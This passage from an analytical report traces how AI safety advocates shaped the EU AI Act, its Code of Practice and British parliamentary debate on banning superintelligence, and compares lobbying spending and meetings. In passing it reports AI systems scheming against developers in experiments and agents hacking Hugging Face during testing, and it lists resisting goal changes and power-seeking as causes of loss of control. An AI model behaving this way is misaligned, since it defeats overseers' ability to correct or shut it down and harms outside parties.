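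The wording of the definition is similarly ambiguous evidence of FLI's influence. The final version covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). FLI's suggested definitions also referred to generality and a wide range of distinct tasks, and Brakel and Uuk had called the word "distinct" crucial. But Brakel and Uuk described their definition of general-purpose systems as a combination of the Council's and Parliament's texts, and Parliament's text already referred to generality and "distinctive tasks". At most, FLI may have helped change "distinctive" to "distinct".

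The origin of the Act's language on loss of control is much easier to trace. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible systemic risks. The same phrase appears in the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, five weeks before the deal. The recital attributes its list to "international approaches", and other items in it follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries published two days before the summit. The drafters almost certainly copied from these texts. The people who brought the argument about loss of control to Downing Street therefore also affected EU law, perhaps more directly than advocates in Brussels did.

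### Rival explanations

ChatGPT is the best explanation for Parliament's urgency in 2023, but several groups had their own reasons for wanting duties on model makers. Researchers led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued in a policy brief, which MediaWell reproduces in part, that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and must not be exempt from the Act. More than 50 people and institutions supported them. Many of these researchers were sceptical of talk about extinction, so their agreement with FLI on this point counts as independent pressure, unlike a letter from two organisations with the same funder.

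Smaller companies had a commercial reason to want rules for general-purpose models. If the law regulated only applications, a firm with ten employees would be responsible for faults in a model it had bought from Google. The European Digital SME Alliance made this complaint on behalf of 45,000 enterprises, and FLI cited it in arguing against the French, German and Italian proposal. The final Act requires model providers to give information to companies building on their models, which meets part of the smaller companies' demand and would make sense even if advanced AI posed no danger.

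The European start-ups are the most likely cause of the weakening that followed. In an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that used process tracing, Wang (2025) observed that legislators made the text stricter until June 2023, despite heavy lobbying by American companies, and softened it after Mistral and Aleph Alpha became involved. Wang attributes this to the start-ups' access to their own governments, the credibility of their technical information, and their appeal to European technological independence. The timing supports this explanation, but the trilogue also began in June 2023. National governments were then negotiating directly with Parliament, so opposition from France and Germany would have mattered more regardless of who prompted it.

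Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Stanislas Polu, founder of the French start-up Dust, who wrote after a dinner with Macron that he could say something one week and see the state announce it the next. But a founder has as much reason to exaggerate his influence as a university does. Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers are better evidence of start-up influence. In them, the company asked Germany to regulate applications and not models, which became the German position. But Microsoft and OpenAI had made the same argument earlier, and Germany could have taken it from them.

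A strict tier probably survived in part because Parliament refused to accept self-regulation. The threshold also made a compromise easier, because it put the heaviest duties on American companies and, at the time, spared the European ones. This suited both the advocates of long-term safety, who wanted the strictest rules on the largest models, and the start-ups, who wanted to avoid those rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us". The idea of a top class of models was also circulating by then. The Future Society had singled out "cutting-edge models" in a report and pointed out that their developers warned regulators of great dangers while racing to build more capable ones.

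FLI's strongest claim to influence is probably that it helped keep general-purpose AI on the agenda before ChatGPT, when few others had a reason to work on it. Without that work, Parliament would very likely still have added some rules in 2023, but with less preparation and a less developed text to amend.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should evaluate a model or when a risk is too high, and leaves that to the Code of Practice. In the autumn of 2024 the AI Office appointed independent experts to write the Code, in four working groups: transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures to reduce them, and governance inside companies. About a thousand people could comment on each draft.

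Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning who had signed both 2023 open letters, chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP, chaired the governance group, with Markus Anderljung of GovAI as a vice-chair. Safety researchers had gone from answering consultations to drafting the text, although the Commission could still refuse to approve it.

The first draft, in November 2024, listed loss of control as a systemic risk alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, discrimination and the automation of AI research. Loss of control stayed in every later version. Meyer found that the first two drafts also treated large-scale discrimination and threats to democratic values, such as interference in elections, as systemic risks, but the third, in March 2025, let companies choose whether to consider them.

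The politicians who had negotiated the Act for Parliament and the Spanish presidency protested in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, 2025). They argued that the drafters had confused the test for which developers have extra duties with the range of risks those developers must assess. The Act bases the test on a model's capabilities, but the risks are wider and include harm to fundamental rights and democracy even if it does not come from some exceptional new capability. The signatories asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to reject a code that left out these wider risks. Schaake told Meyer that the letter made strong points about the law's scope.

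The final version, published on 10 July 2025, gave them part of what they wanted. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide what to assess, but only four risks always count as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The text describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed and power-seeking among the possible causes. Bostrom and Russell had made much the same argument a decade earlier, to audiences that often thought it was science fiction.

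Safety researchers' influence on this document is unusually easy to show, because some of them wrote it. It is less clear whether other drafters would have produced something different. They would also have had the Act's recital to work from, so loss of control would probably have appeared in some form. The detailed list of causes is more likely to depend on who wrote it.

### Signatures and complaints

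A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Rights groups complained of the opposite problem. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl based on interviews and lobbying papers, concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the process and had secured a much weaker Code. Its account of unequal access is convincing, but it is less clear whether this affected the treatment of loss of control, since the drafters kept that subject throughout. The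 companies had less reason to oppose it than a duty to assess discrimination or disclose what they had copied, because their published safety policies already covered parts of it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before the duties began have longer to comply.

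The AI Office used its powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent two sets of formal requests for information on 29 August. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead reports that more than 30 companies were questioned about safety. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right, in which case fewer companies received the safety questions, which are the ones relevant to loss of control. A request is a preliminary step and does not imply that a company has broken the law.

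That summer's incidents exposed a problem with the Act's scope. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale, but AI agents can harm people outside the company during that stage, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. In September 2023 Microsoft had asked member states to exempt foundation models that were not on the market, according to the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Microsoft's request may not have caused the exemption, because product safety law normally starts at the point of sale.

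Officials and legislators disagree about how large the gap is. Benifei and three other MEPs argue that it leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express). No court has yet ruled on the dispute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents by late November.

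The AI Office also has few staff for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Testing Anthropic's Mythos took months because of American export controls. Voss, who had resisted the broad rules of March 2023, said that enforcement was not at the level he wanted, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). He now criticises the Commission for doing too little, but he has not necessarily changed his mind, since his earlier objection was to treating chatbots as high-risk.

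Some of the early advocates have a formal role in this work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2014 Oxford and Cambridge brief, chairs the Scientific Panel of 60 experts that advises the AI Office, and Nicolas Moës, formerly of The Future Society, is vice-chair. The panel can formally warn the AI Office that a model poses a systemic risk. Haas expected expert networks to have lasting influence by taking such posts inside institutions. FLI has instead become a source of information that others rely on. It publishes Uuk's fortnightly newsletter and a searchable version of the Act, and claims that 60,000 professionals use its website every week. People who look up an article of the law there do not necessarily share FLI's views.

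### Delays and new proposals

The rules on systemic risk stayed in place when a turn against regulation delayed other parts of the Act. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the EU as starting to move from regulation towards innovation, under pressure from American and Chinese competition. The main result for the AI Act was an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, negotiations broke down in the spring of 2026 over machinery and medical devices. The Omnibus nevertheless entered into force on 27 July.

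According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring until December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. The reasons given were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. They already applied, and the strictest ones affect a few mostly American companies, so European manufacturers had less reason to lobby against them.

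FLI lost a related campaign over the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. FLI had published recommendations on the directive, but the Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. After the Hugging Face attack, Benifei and his colleagues named the lack of such rules as one of the gaps in the law.

By autumn 2026 EU leaders were again discussing the speed of AI development. Von der Leyen proposed talks with the main laboratories on how to "pace" it. Finland and Norway called for an international body to monitor AI safety, with support from 20 other countries and the EU, according to Uuk. In Parliament, Vice-President Victor Negrescu joined a discussion of catastrophic risk and agreed that a global approach was necessary, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.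 These proposals would not limit the development of superintelligence. In late September the *New York Times*, as summarised in Uuk's October newsletter, reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to strengthen regulation, since doing so might harm Europe if other countries did not follow.

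## Campaign records: briefing British parliamentarians on superintelligence

Most of the advocates described so far worked on texts that officials were already drafting. ControlAI instead began with legislators, most of whom knew little about the subject, and asked them to sign a public statement containing the word "extinction". It has published more figures than most campaigns, so readers can assess how much evidence they provide.

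### How the briefings work

leticiagarcia (2025), a policy adviser at ControlAI, gives the fullest account of the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. Writing to people she had no connection with worked better than she expected. If they did not reply, she wrote again, often more than once, because she assumed that busy staff answer whatever is at the top of their inbox. She reports that nobody got angry and some people thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

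Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd or the Northern Ireland Assembly. She also held eight meetings with staff alone, which she found useful for testing new arguments because staff are more open about what they have not understood.

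She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of programs like ChatGPT. An MP has perhaps three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so a 45-minute briefing may have been the longest conversation about AI that some members had had. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.

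The briefing relies heavily on other people's authority. The adviser first hands over the 2023 statement on extinction risk and waits while the legislator reads the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it, because she expects a legislator to doubt a stranger who claims that AI could kill everyone. She then explains how developers train AI systems, and that models have been caught scheming against their developers in experiments. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety before the public uses them. Some legislators suspect the company heads of exaggerating to attract investment. She answers that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak.

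At the end she asks for a signature. People had told ControlAI that no legislator would sign anything so strongly worded, but about one in three of those she briefed did. This suggests that insiders overestimated how much the word "extinction" would frighten backbenchers.

However, signing is a smaller commitment than it sounds. According to the adviser, signatories acknowledged the concern about extinction and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of that kind, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy.

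### Awareness before policy

ControlAI says it aims to build "common knowledge". In the strict sense, a fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. This explains why ControlAI wants public signatures as well as private sympathy. A backbencher who worries about superintelligence may stay silent for fear of looking eccentric, but is less likely to do so after seeing a list of a hundred colleagues who have signed.

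In an impact report, ControlAI (2026) argues that countries will not spend money and diplomatic effort on preventing superintelligence until their leaders understand the danger. Under its plan, informed governments with public support could then ban its development at home. A coalition of such countries could negotiate international agreements modelled on those against the spread of nuclear weapons, and enforce them through inspections and sanctions.

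British experience supports only part of this. Rishi Sunak created AISI in 2023, before most legislators had heard the argument about loss of control, so a prime minister can act without a well-informed Parliament. But MPs have to vote for a law, and may later have to defend it against companies that want it repealed. The theory also requires "deep awareness", which a 45-minute meeting that relies on famous names may not produce.

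### Signatures and denominators

ControlAI says it began with cold outreach to all British lawmakers. The Commons, the Lords and the three devolved legislatures together had roughly 1,750 members in 2025. The table uses that number throughout, although membership has changed slightly since.

| Date | British lawmakers briefed | Supporters | Share of those briefed | Share of all 1,750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
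| May 2025 | Over 70 | About 23 (calculated) | About one in three (reported) | 1.3% |
| January 2026 | At most 179 (calculated from March figures) | Over 110 | About one in two (reported); at least 61% (calculated) | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Not published | Over 125 | Unknown | 7.1% |

The July number comes from Ahmed (2026), *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. The January calculation starts with the 279 lawmakers ControlAI reported in March 2026 that it had briefed, not counting more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. Over 100 of the 279 were in Canada and Germany, which leaves at most 179 in Britain. Dividing 110 supporters by 179 gives 61 per cent, more than the "one in two" given in the same report.

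Both numbers can be right if some supporters never had a briefing. Half of 179 is about 90, so 20 or more people would have signed for some other reason, perhaps because a colleague asked them. Under ControlAI's theory, this should happen once a subject becomes respectable. But the mismatch could also come from loose rounding, or from counting briefings and supporters in different ways.

The rise from one in three to one in two does not show that the briefings became more persuasive, because people had more time to decide before the later count. About 23 of the first 70 people had signed by May 2025. If 12 more of them signed that autumn, half of the group would have signed without any improvement in the briefing.

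The list also grew more slowly after January 2026. It gained about 87 names in the eight months to January, or 11 a month, and about 15 in the next six months. Perhaps most parliamentarians willing to sign had already done so. ControlAI was also moving staff time to other countries and to specific policies, so the slowdown does not necessarily mean that the campaign was failing.

These percentages do not measure the campaign's effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Without the campaign there would have been no signatures, because nobody signs a statement they have never seen. Measuring the effect on beliefs requires a comparison with legislators ControlAI did not brief, but they differ from those it did. A member who gives 45 minutes to a group that warns about AI is probably more worried about AI than one who ignores five emails. If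 only 7 per cent of the 1,750 had been sympathetic from the start, ControlAI could have filled its list by finding them rather than by changing anybody's mind, though that might still be worthwhile.

ControlAI could test the effect of its briefings with little extra effort. Since its staff cannot brief everyone at once, they could choose at random whom to approach first, then compare that group's speeches and written questions with those of members still waiting. They would measure the outcome from the parliamentary record rather than the campaign's own notes.

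The signatories also hold a range of opinions. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, worries that Britain depends entirely on American and Chinese models. She told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails, all of which someone who opposes a ban could also support.

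### The debates in Parliament

Supporters' later actions are a better sign of commitment, because a speech or an amendment takes time and invites criticism. ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords, probably those of 8 and 29 January 2026.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, he quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on future AI systems that might evade human control. The transcript on Westminster Brief shows a hereditary peer urging the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. These requests closely match ControlAI's programme, so the campaign probably had some influence. The MI5 warning could have prompted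 a debate without any campaign, but probably not those three requests.

In the second debate, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, raised the idea of an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. He cited the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose inquiry in the 1980s led to strict legal limits on embryo research and a licensing body to enforce them. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018, called the debate "extremely profound and thoughtful" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). He said that his committee had recommended the Warnock approach to AI and that governments had not followed it. The committee had also set superintelligence aside, so the subject had gained standing in the Lords in eight years. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, began with AI's benefits for science, public services and economic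 growth.

Neither debate obliged ministers to act, but questions in Parliament do make them state a position. On 3 February Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence and how it would affect Britain. Lord Leong answered, according to Parallel Parliament, that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. He put the possibility on the record as the view of some experts and did not promise any action.

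Supporters also tried to amend the government's cyber security bill. By March, one had submitted an amendment that described superintelligent AI as a threat to national security and human oversight. Peers later proposed a more practical "kill switch" that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the government publicly rejected the kill switch. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. The Lords could still have voted for the powers, but the Commons was unlikely to keep them.

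### The Sobel bill and the September letter

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, used the Ten Minute Rule to introduce the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* identifies ControlAI as the bill's author. It is less clear how much the group influenced the timing, because the bill came soon after the summer's incidents with AI agents, which would have made almost any AI safety proposal easier to promote.

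The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence and let the authorities monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute to it. According to Mondaq, the bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses rather than by how far it outperforms people. A system would count if it could seriously damage British security because it was able to displace, get around or subvert the human authorities responsible.

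This definition avoids arguments over what intelligence is, but it makes the ban difficult to apply because nobody could safely test whether a system met it. In practice, enforcement would rely mostly on the controls on precursors, and their cost would depend on where a regulator set the threshold.

ControlAI's earlier proposals suggest how low that line might be. In a reply to readers, leticiagarcia described a licence for training any model with more than 10^25 operations, which is also the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Cloud companies would need a separate licence if their computers exceeded 10^17 operations a second. At the rate used in the earlier example, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 250 chips would reach that limit. They would need just over three years to train a model at the first threshold. The cloud licence would make it harder for a developer to avoid attention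 by spreading its work among small suppliers, but it would also affect many firms that could never build a leading model.

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists supporters from across the parties, including the Labour left-winger John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. Fifteen of the signatories had been ministers, and another, Robin Butler, had led the civil service. Their support counts for more than most because they know from experience what a government department can do and have reputations to protect.

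The letter is the clearest evidence of support for a ban rather than regulation. Fewer people signed it than the 125 or more who had backed the original campaign, as one would expect for a more demanding request. But ControlAI had been collecting names for the original campaign for well over a year, and the totals alone do not show how many people signed both.

### The government's reply

The government had already refused to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. It did say it was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). After the letter, it repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

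Ministers had been giving cautious answers about superintelligence for months. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, acknowledged considerable uncertainty about superintelligence in December 2025 but wrote that the government must take the possibility seriously. When asked the next month about the promised AI bill, he replied that the government did not speculate about future legislation and that existing rules already applied to AI. By July 2026 a minister was telling the Lords about a forthcoming bill on "regulation for growth", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In these answers, ministers accepted that the risk deserves attention but left new legal duties on developers for later, if at all.

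The Commons listed the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. There appears to be no published report of a debate or vote on it that day, which would be normal for a bill of its kind. Bills from MPs who won places in an annual ballot come first on these Fridays, and a single MP can block any bill the House has not reached by the end of the sitting by calling out "object". The bill had not become law by the end of the month, when Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda.

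That promise resembles half of the letter's request, but Burnham did not propose prohibiting superintelligence. Sobel had also argued in an article that AI safety must form part of Britain's G20 presidency. The campaign may have helped, but Burnham had other reasons to use the presidency this way, including warnings from his own AI Security Institute.

### Protests, constituents and other countries

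PauseAI, an international group that wants developers to stop training more powerful models, holds street protests as well as contacting politicians. In June 2025 its British supporters demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London offices, accusing the company of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety information it had promised to publish. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint. ControlAI's September letter drew a similar number of signatures, but PauseAI was making a much easier request, since it asked a company to keep an existing promise.

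The group has had some success in the Commons too. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, thanked PauseAI's staff for their help when he opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025. He spoke in Westminster Hall, the secondary chamber, where debates cannot end in a vote on the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It is hard to tell whether the protests contributed to any of this, because PauseAI was also writing to politicians at the time.

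ControlAI also encourages the public to contact their representatives. By its own count, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had sent over 160,000 messages by January 2026. The count does not separate the two countries, but even if every message had gone to a British MP, each would have received about 250 on average in just over a year. That could be enough for an office to notice, especially if many arrived together, but the count is not evidence that MPs read the messages or changed their minds because of them.

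ControlAI has used its British method in Germany and Canada, with one employee in each country. The number of lawmakers briefed there rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months, which suggests that legislators outside Britain will also accept meetings. But the group's published summary does not include the number of German supporters, so it is too early to know whether German legislators are as willing to sign as British ones.

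### Whether to ask for a ban

Many advisers worry that a group demanding a ban will lose officials' trust. The September letter weakens that argument in Parliament's case, because fifteen former ministers evidently did not think signing it would embarrass them. But officials and serving ministers, whose trust advisers depend on most, may judge differently. Demanding a ban might also help moderates by making a narrower measure look reasonable. The government's interest in "targeted action" is consistent with this, but ministers may have preferred such measures all along.

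Enforcement is a more practical difficulty. In November 2026 the mayor of Bloomington, Indiana, announced that she would veto a ban on superintelligence that her city council had passed 7–0. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had, and worried that enforcement might mean monitoring private digital activity. A national government has far more authority than a city, and large data centres are hard to hide, so a British regulator could probably find the biggest projects. It would still need to decide which of them were heading towards superintelligence. The surveillance problem would also grow as dangerous systems came to need less computing power.

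The hardest objection is that the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese. A British law would not apply to most of them. It would apply to Google DeepMind's work in London, but Google could move that work abroad. On China, leticiagarcia answers that racing to build a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. That is a reason for the leading countries to stop racing, but it does not address what Britain should do if they continue.

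ControlAI's fuller answer is the coalition, with Britain going first. There is some interest in the United States. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a bill by Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it in a personal capacity. But the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Donald Trump opposes much milder controls.

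ControlAI takes the history of nuclear weapons as its model, and that history is somewhat encouraging for the campaigners. In 1958, Ireland, a small country without nuclear weapons, began pressing the United Nations for an agreement against their spread. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a text.

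## Records of money, meetings and staff

ControlAI's counts of briefings and signatures are self-reported. Public registers are a partial check on such claims, because ministers, EU officials and lobbyists have to disclose some of their meetings and money, whether or not the information flatters them. Most of these disclosures only show access to policymakers, which is the lowest level of outcome. They are still useful because private advice usually requires access, and because the registers also cover the advocates' opponents.

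### Spending in Brussels

The EU Transparency Register is a public list of organisations that try to influence the EU institutions. Each organisation fills in its own entry. Registration is voluntary in law, but many Commission officials are allowed to meet only registered lobbyists, so anyone who wants regular meetings has to join. Companies declare what they spend on EU lobbying. Since September 2021, organisations that consider themselves non-commercial have had to declare their whole budget and main funders instead, so the register usually can't be used to compare a campaign group's lobbying spending with a company's.

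FLI is an exception because it volunteered a spending figure in a section for further information. According to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*, it declared €446,619 for EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and the services of Dentons Global Advisors, a consultancy. Six people did the work, equivalent to 3.25 full-time posts. The Future Society's entry of September 2024, archived by LobbyFacts, listed four people sharing the equivalent of two full-time posts.

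The company figures below come from LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

| Organisation | Declared annual spending on EU lobbying | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | €10 million or more | Entry on 11 May 2026 |
| Amazon | €9 million | Entry on 11 May 2026 |
| Apple | €8 million | Entry on 11 May 2026 |
| Microsoft | €7 million | Entry on 11 May 2026 |
| FLI | €446,619 | Calendar year 2024 |

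Meta alone declared at least 22 times as much as FLI. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* puts the whole technology industry at €151 million a year and 890 full-time lobbyists. These totals include lobbying on data protection, competition and many other subjects, and companies do not declare how much they spend on AI. The amount is probably substantial, since AI was the subject they lobbied on most in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). If Meta spent only a tenth of its lobbying budget on AI, that would still be more than twice FLI's entire EU spending.

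The declarations can be too high or too low. In 2025 LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the register's staff about suspicious entries, which led to corrections totalling €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of that was money organisations had failed to declare, and the rest was reductions and deleted entries. LobbyControl still suspects widespread under-reporting. It cites the food company Danone, which declares less than €100,000 a year despite having a Brussels office and at least 2.5 full-time lobbyists. Errors like these could change the order of the companies in the table, but they are very unlikely to close the gap with FLI.

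### Meetings with EU officials

In a November 2023 report, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, including ten with Google, while 12 were with civil society and one was with academics. Members of the European Parliament had logged 277 meetings on AI by 12 October, two thirds of them with industry and about a tenth with civil society. The count included any meeting whose title or related file mentioned AI.

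By these numbers, safety groups did not dominate officials' diaries while the AI Act was under negotiation. But the numbers don't measure how often officials heard about loss of control. "Civil society" includes both FLI and digital rights groups that had different priorities, and "industry" includes OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement on extinction. A meeting with a company could therefore have covered catastrophic risk more than one with a campaign group. A register entry would also leave out the kind of detail recalled by the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who said that OpenAI presented ChatGPT's capabilities to her, assured her that it was doing all it could on safety, and asked for "flexibility".

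Changes over time are harder to interpret because the disclosure rules have changed. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026) counted 27,523 Commission meetings on all subjects between December 2024 and April 2026, more than in the whole of Ursula von der Leyen's first term. NGOs took part in 16 per cent of these meetings. Much of the increase must come from a new rule requiring more than 1,400 officials to publish their meetings. Parliament's records are less reliable because many MEPs do not use an organisation's registered name, so a search for that name can miss meetings.

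The companies that build general-purpose AI models also had more time than other participants with the independent experts drafting the Code of Practice for those models. The companies had their own workshops with the chairs, while about 350 other organisations did not. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, these other participants had to submit questions beforehand and vote for the ones they most wanted answered, and civil society got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed the developers, which may have been true of the plenary meetings.

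Lobbying papers are better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, because an investigator can compare a specific request with what happened next. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. Other people may have wanted the same change.

### Ministers' meetings in London

British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings every quarter. DSIT (2026) gives the minister, the date, the organisation and a short description of each meeting's purpose. For example, it describes Liz Kendall's meeting with Microsoft on 6 October 2025 as an "introductory meeting to discuss UK Tech landscape". mySociety's *Opening up government ministers’ meetings with lobbyists* (2023) describes arguments over whether ministers or their departments must make sure the list is complete.

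The list also leaves out meetings held by political advisers, who do not have to publish them. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* reports that it took a year of freedom of information requests to confirm that Chandra, Keir Starmer's business adviser, had met six large American technology companies between October 2024 and October 2025. *Zoned by the Applicants*, by europeanpowell, notes that Matt Clifford's meetings as Starmer's AI adviser are missing too. The published lists therefore omit the meetings of two of the people best placed to take a company's arguments to the prime minister.

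UK ministers' recorded meetings were heavily weighted towards the technology industry. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the second half of 2024. A *Guardian* analysis, summarised in Arabic by Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, found that technology companies and their lobby groups attended at least 639 meetings with ministers in the two years to October 2025, compared with 75 for campaigners for children's online safety. Peter Kyle, technology secretary for much of that period, responded to such criticism by saying that meeting companies was how to get value for the public, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*.

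Neither count separates meetings about AI safety from those about cloud contracts or copyright. The most thorough British count, by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, covers data centres. According to europeanpowell, who advised on the research, businesses made up 79.3 per cent of the organisations that ministers met about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Safety groups appear in ministers' records too, though not necessarily to discuss safety. In May 2025, for example, GovAI attended a round table that Kyle held on AI and the labour market.

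Records of what was said at meetings can reveal more about influence than a count of them. Kyle met Anthropic three times between January and March 2025, and the company had asked to see both him and Starmer. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) used redacted papers to show what they discussed, including energy for data centres and the future of the AI summits. At one meeting Kyle explained why the government was renaming the AI Safety Institute. On that point he was informing the company of a decision, though someone who only counted meetings might have taken this one as a sign of Anthropic's influence. Kyle also asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a further discussion of artificial general intelligence, so at least part of the interest in the subject came from the minister.

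### Who pays for the policy work

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, recommends which grants Good Ventures should make. Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of £4,251,555 over four years, or about £1.06 million a year, for a programme on the technical side of AI governance. The grant pays for postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics.

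Good Ventures also lists a grant of $5,119,246 to CLTR in August 2024 for general support, which CLTR can spend as it chooses. CLTR works mainly by advising British officials, and a grant of that size pays for many staff whose meetings may never become public. In July 2024, the Talos Network, which helps people start careers in European AI policy, received $662,378.

Less is public about the campaigners. Thanks to Vitalik Buterin's endowment, FLI does not depend on annual grants and can risk annoying other donors. ControlAI's public profile lists no funder. Britain's statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby on behalf of clients, so a group that lobbies for itself does not have to register.

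### People who change jobs

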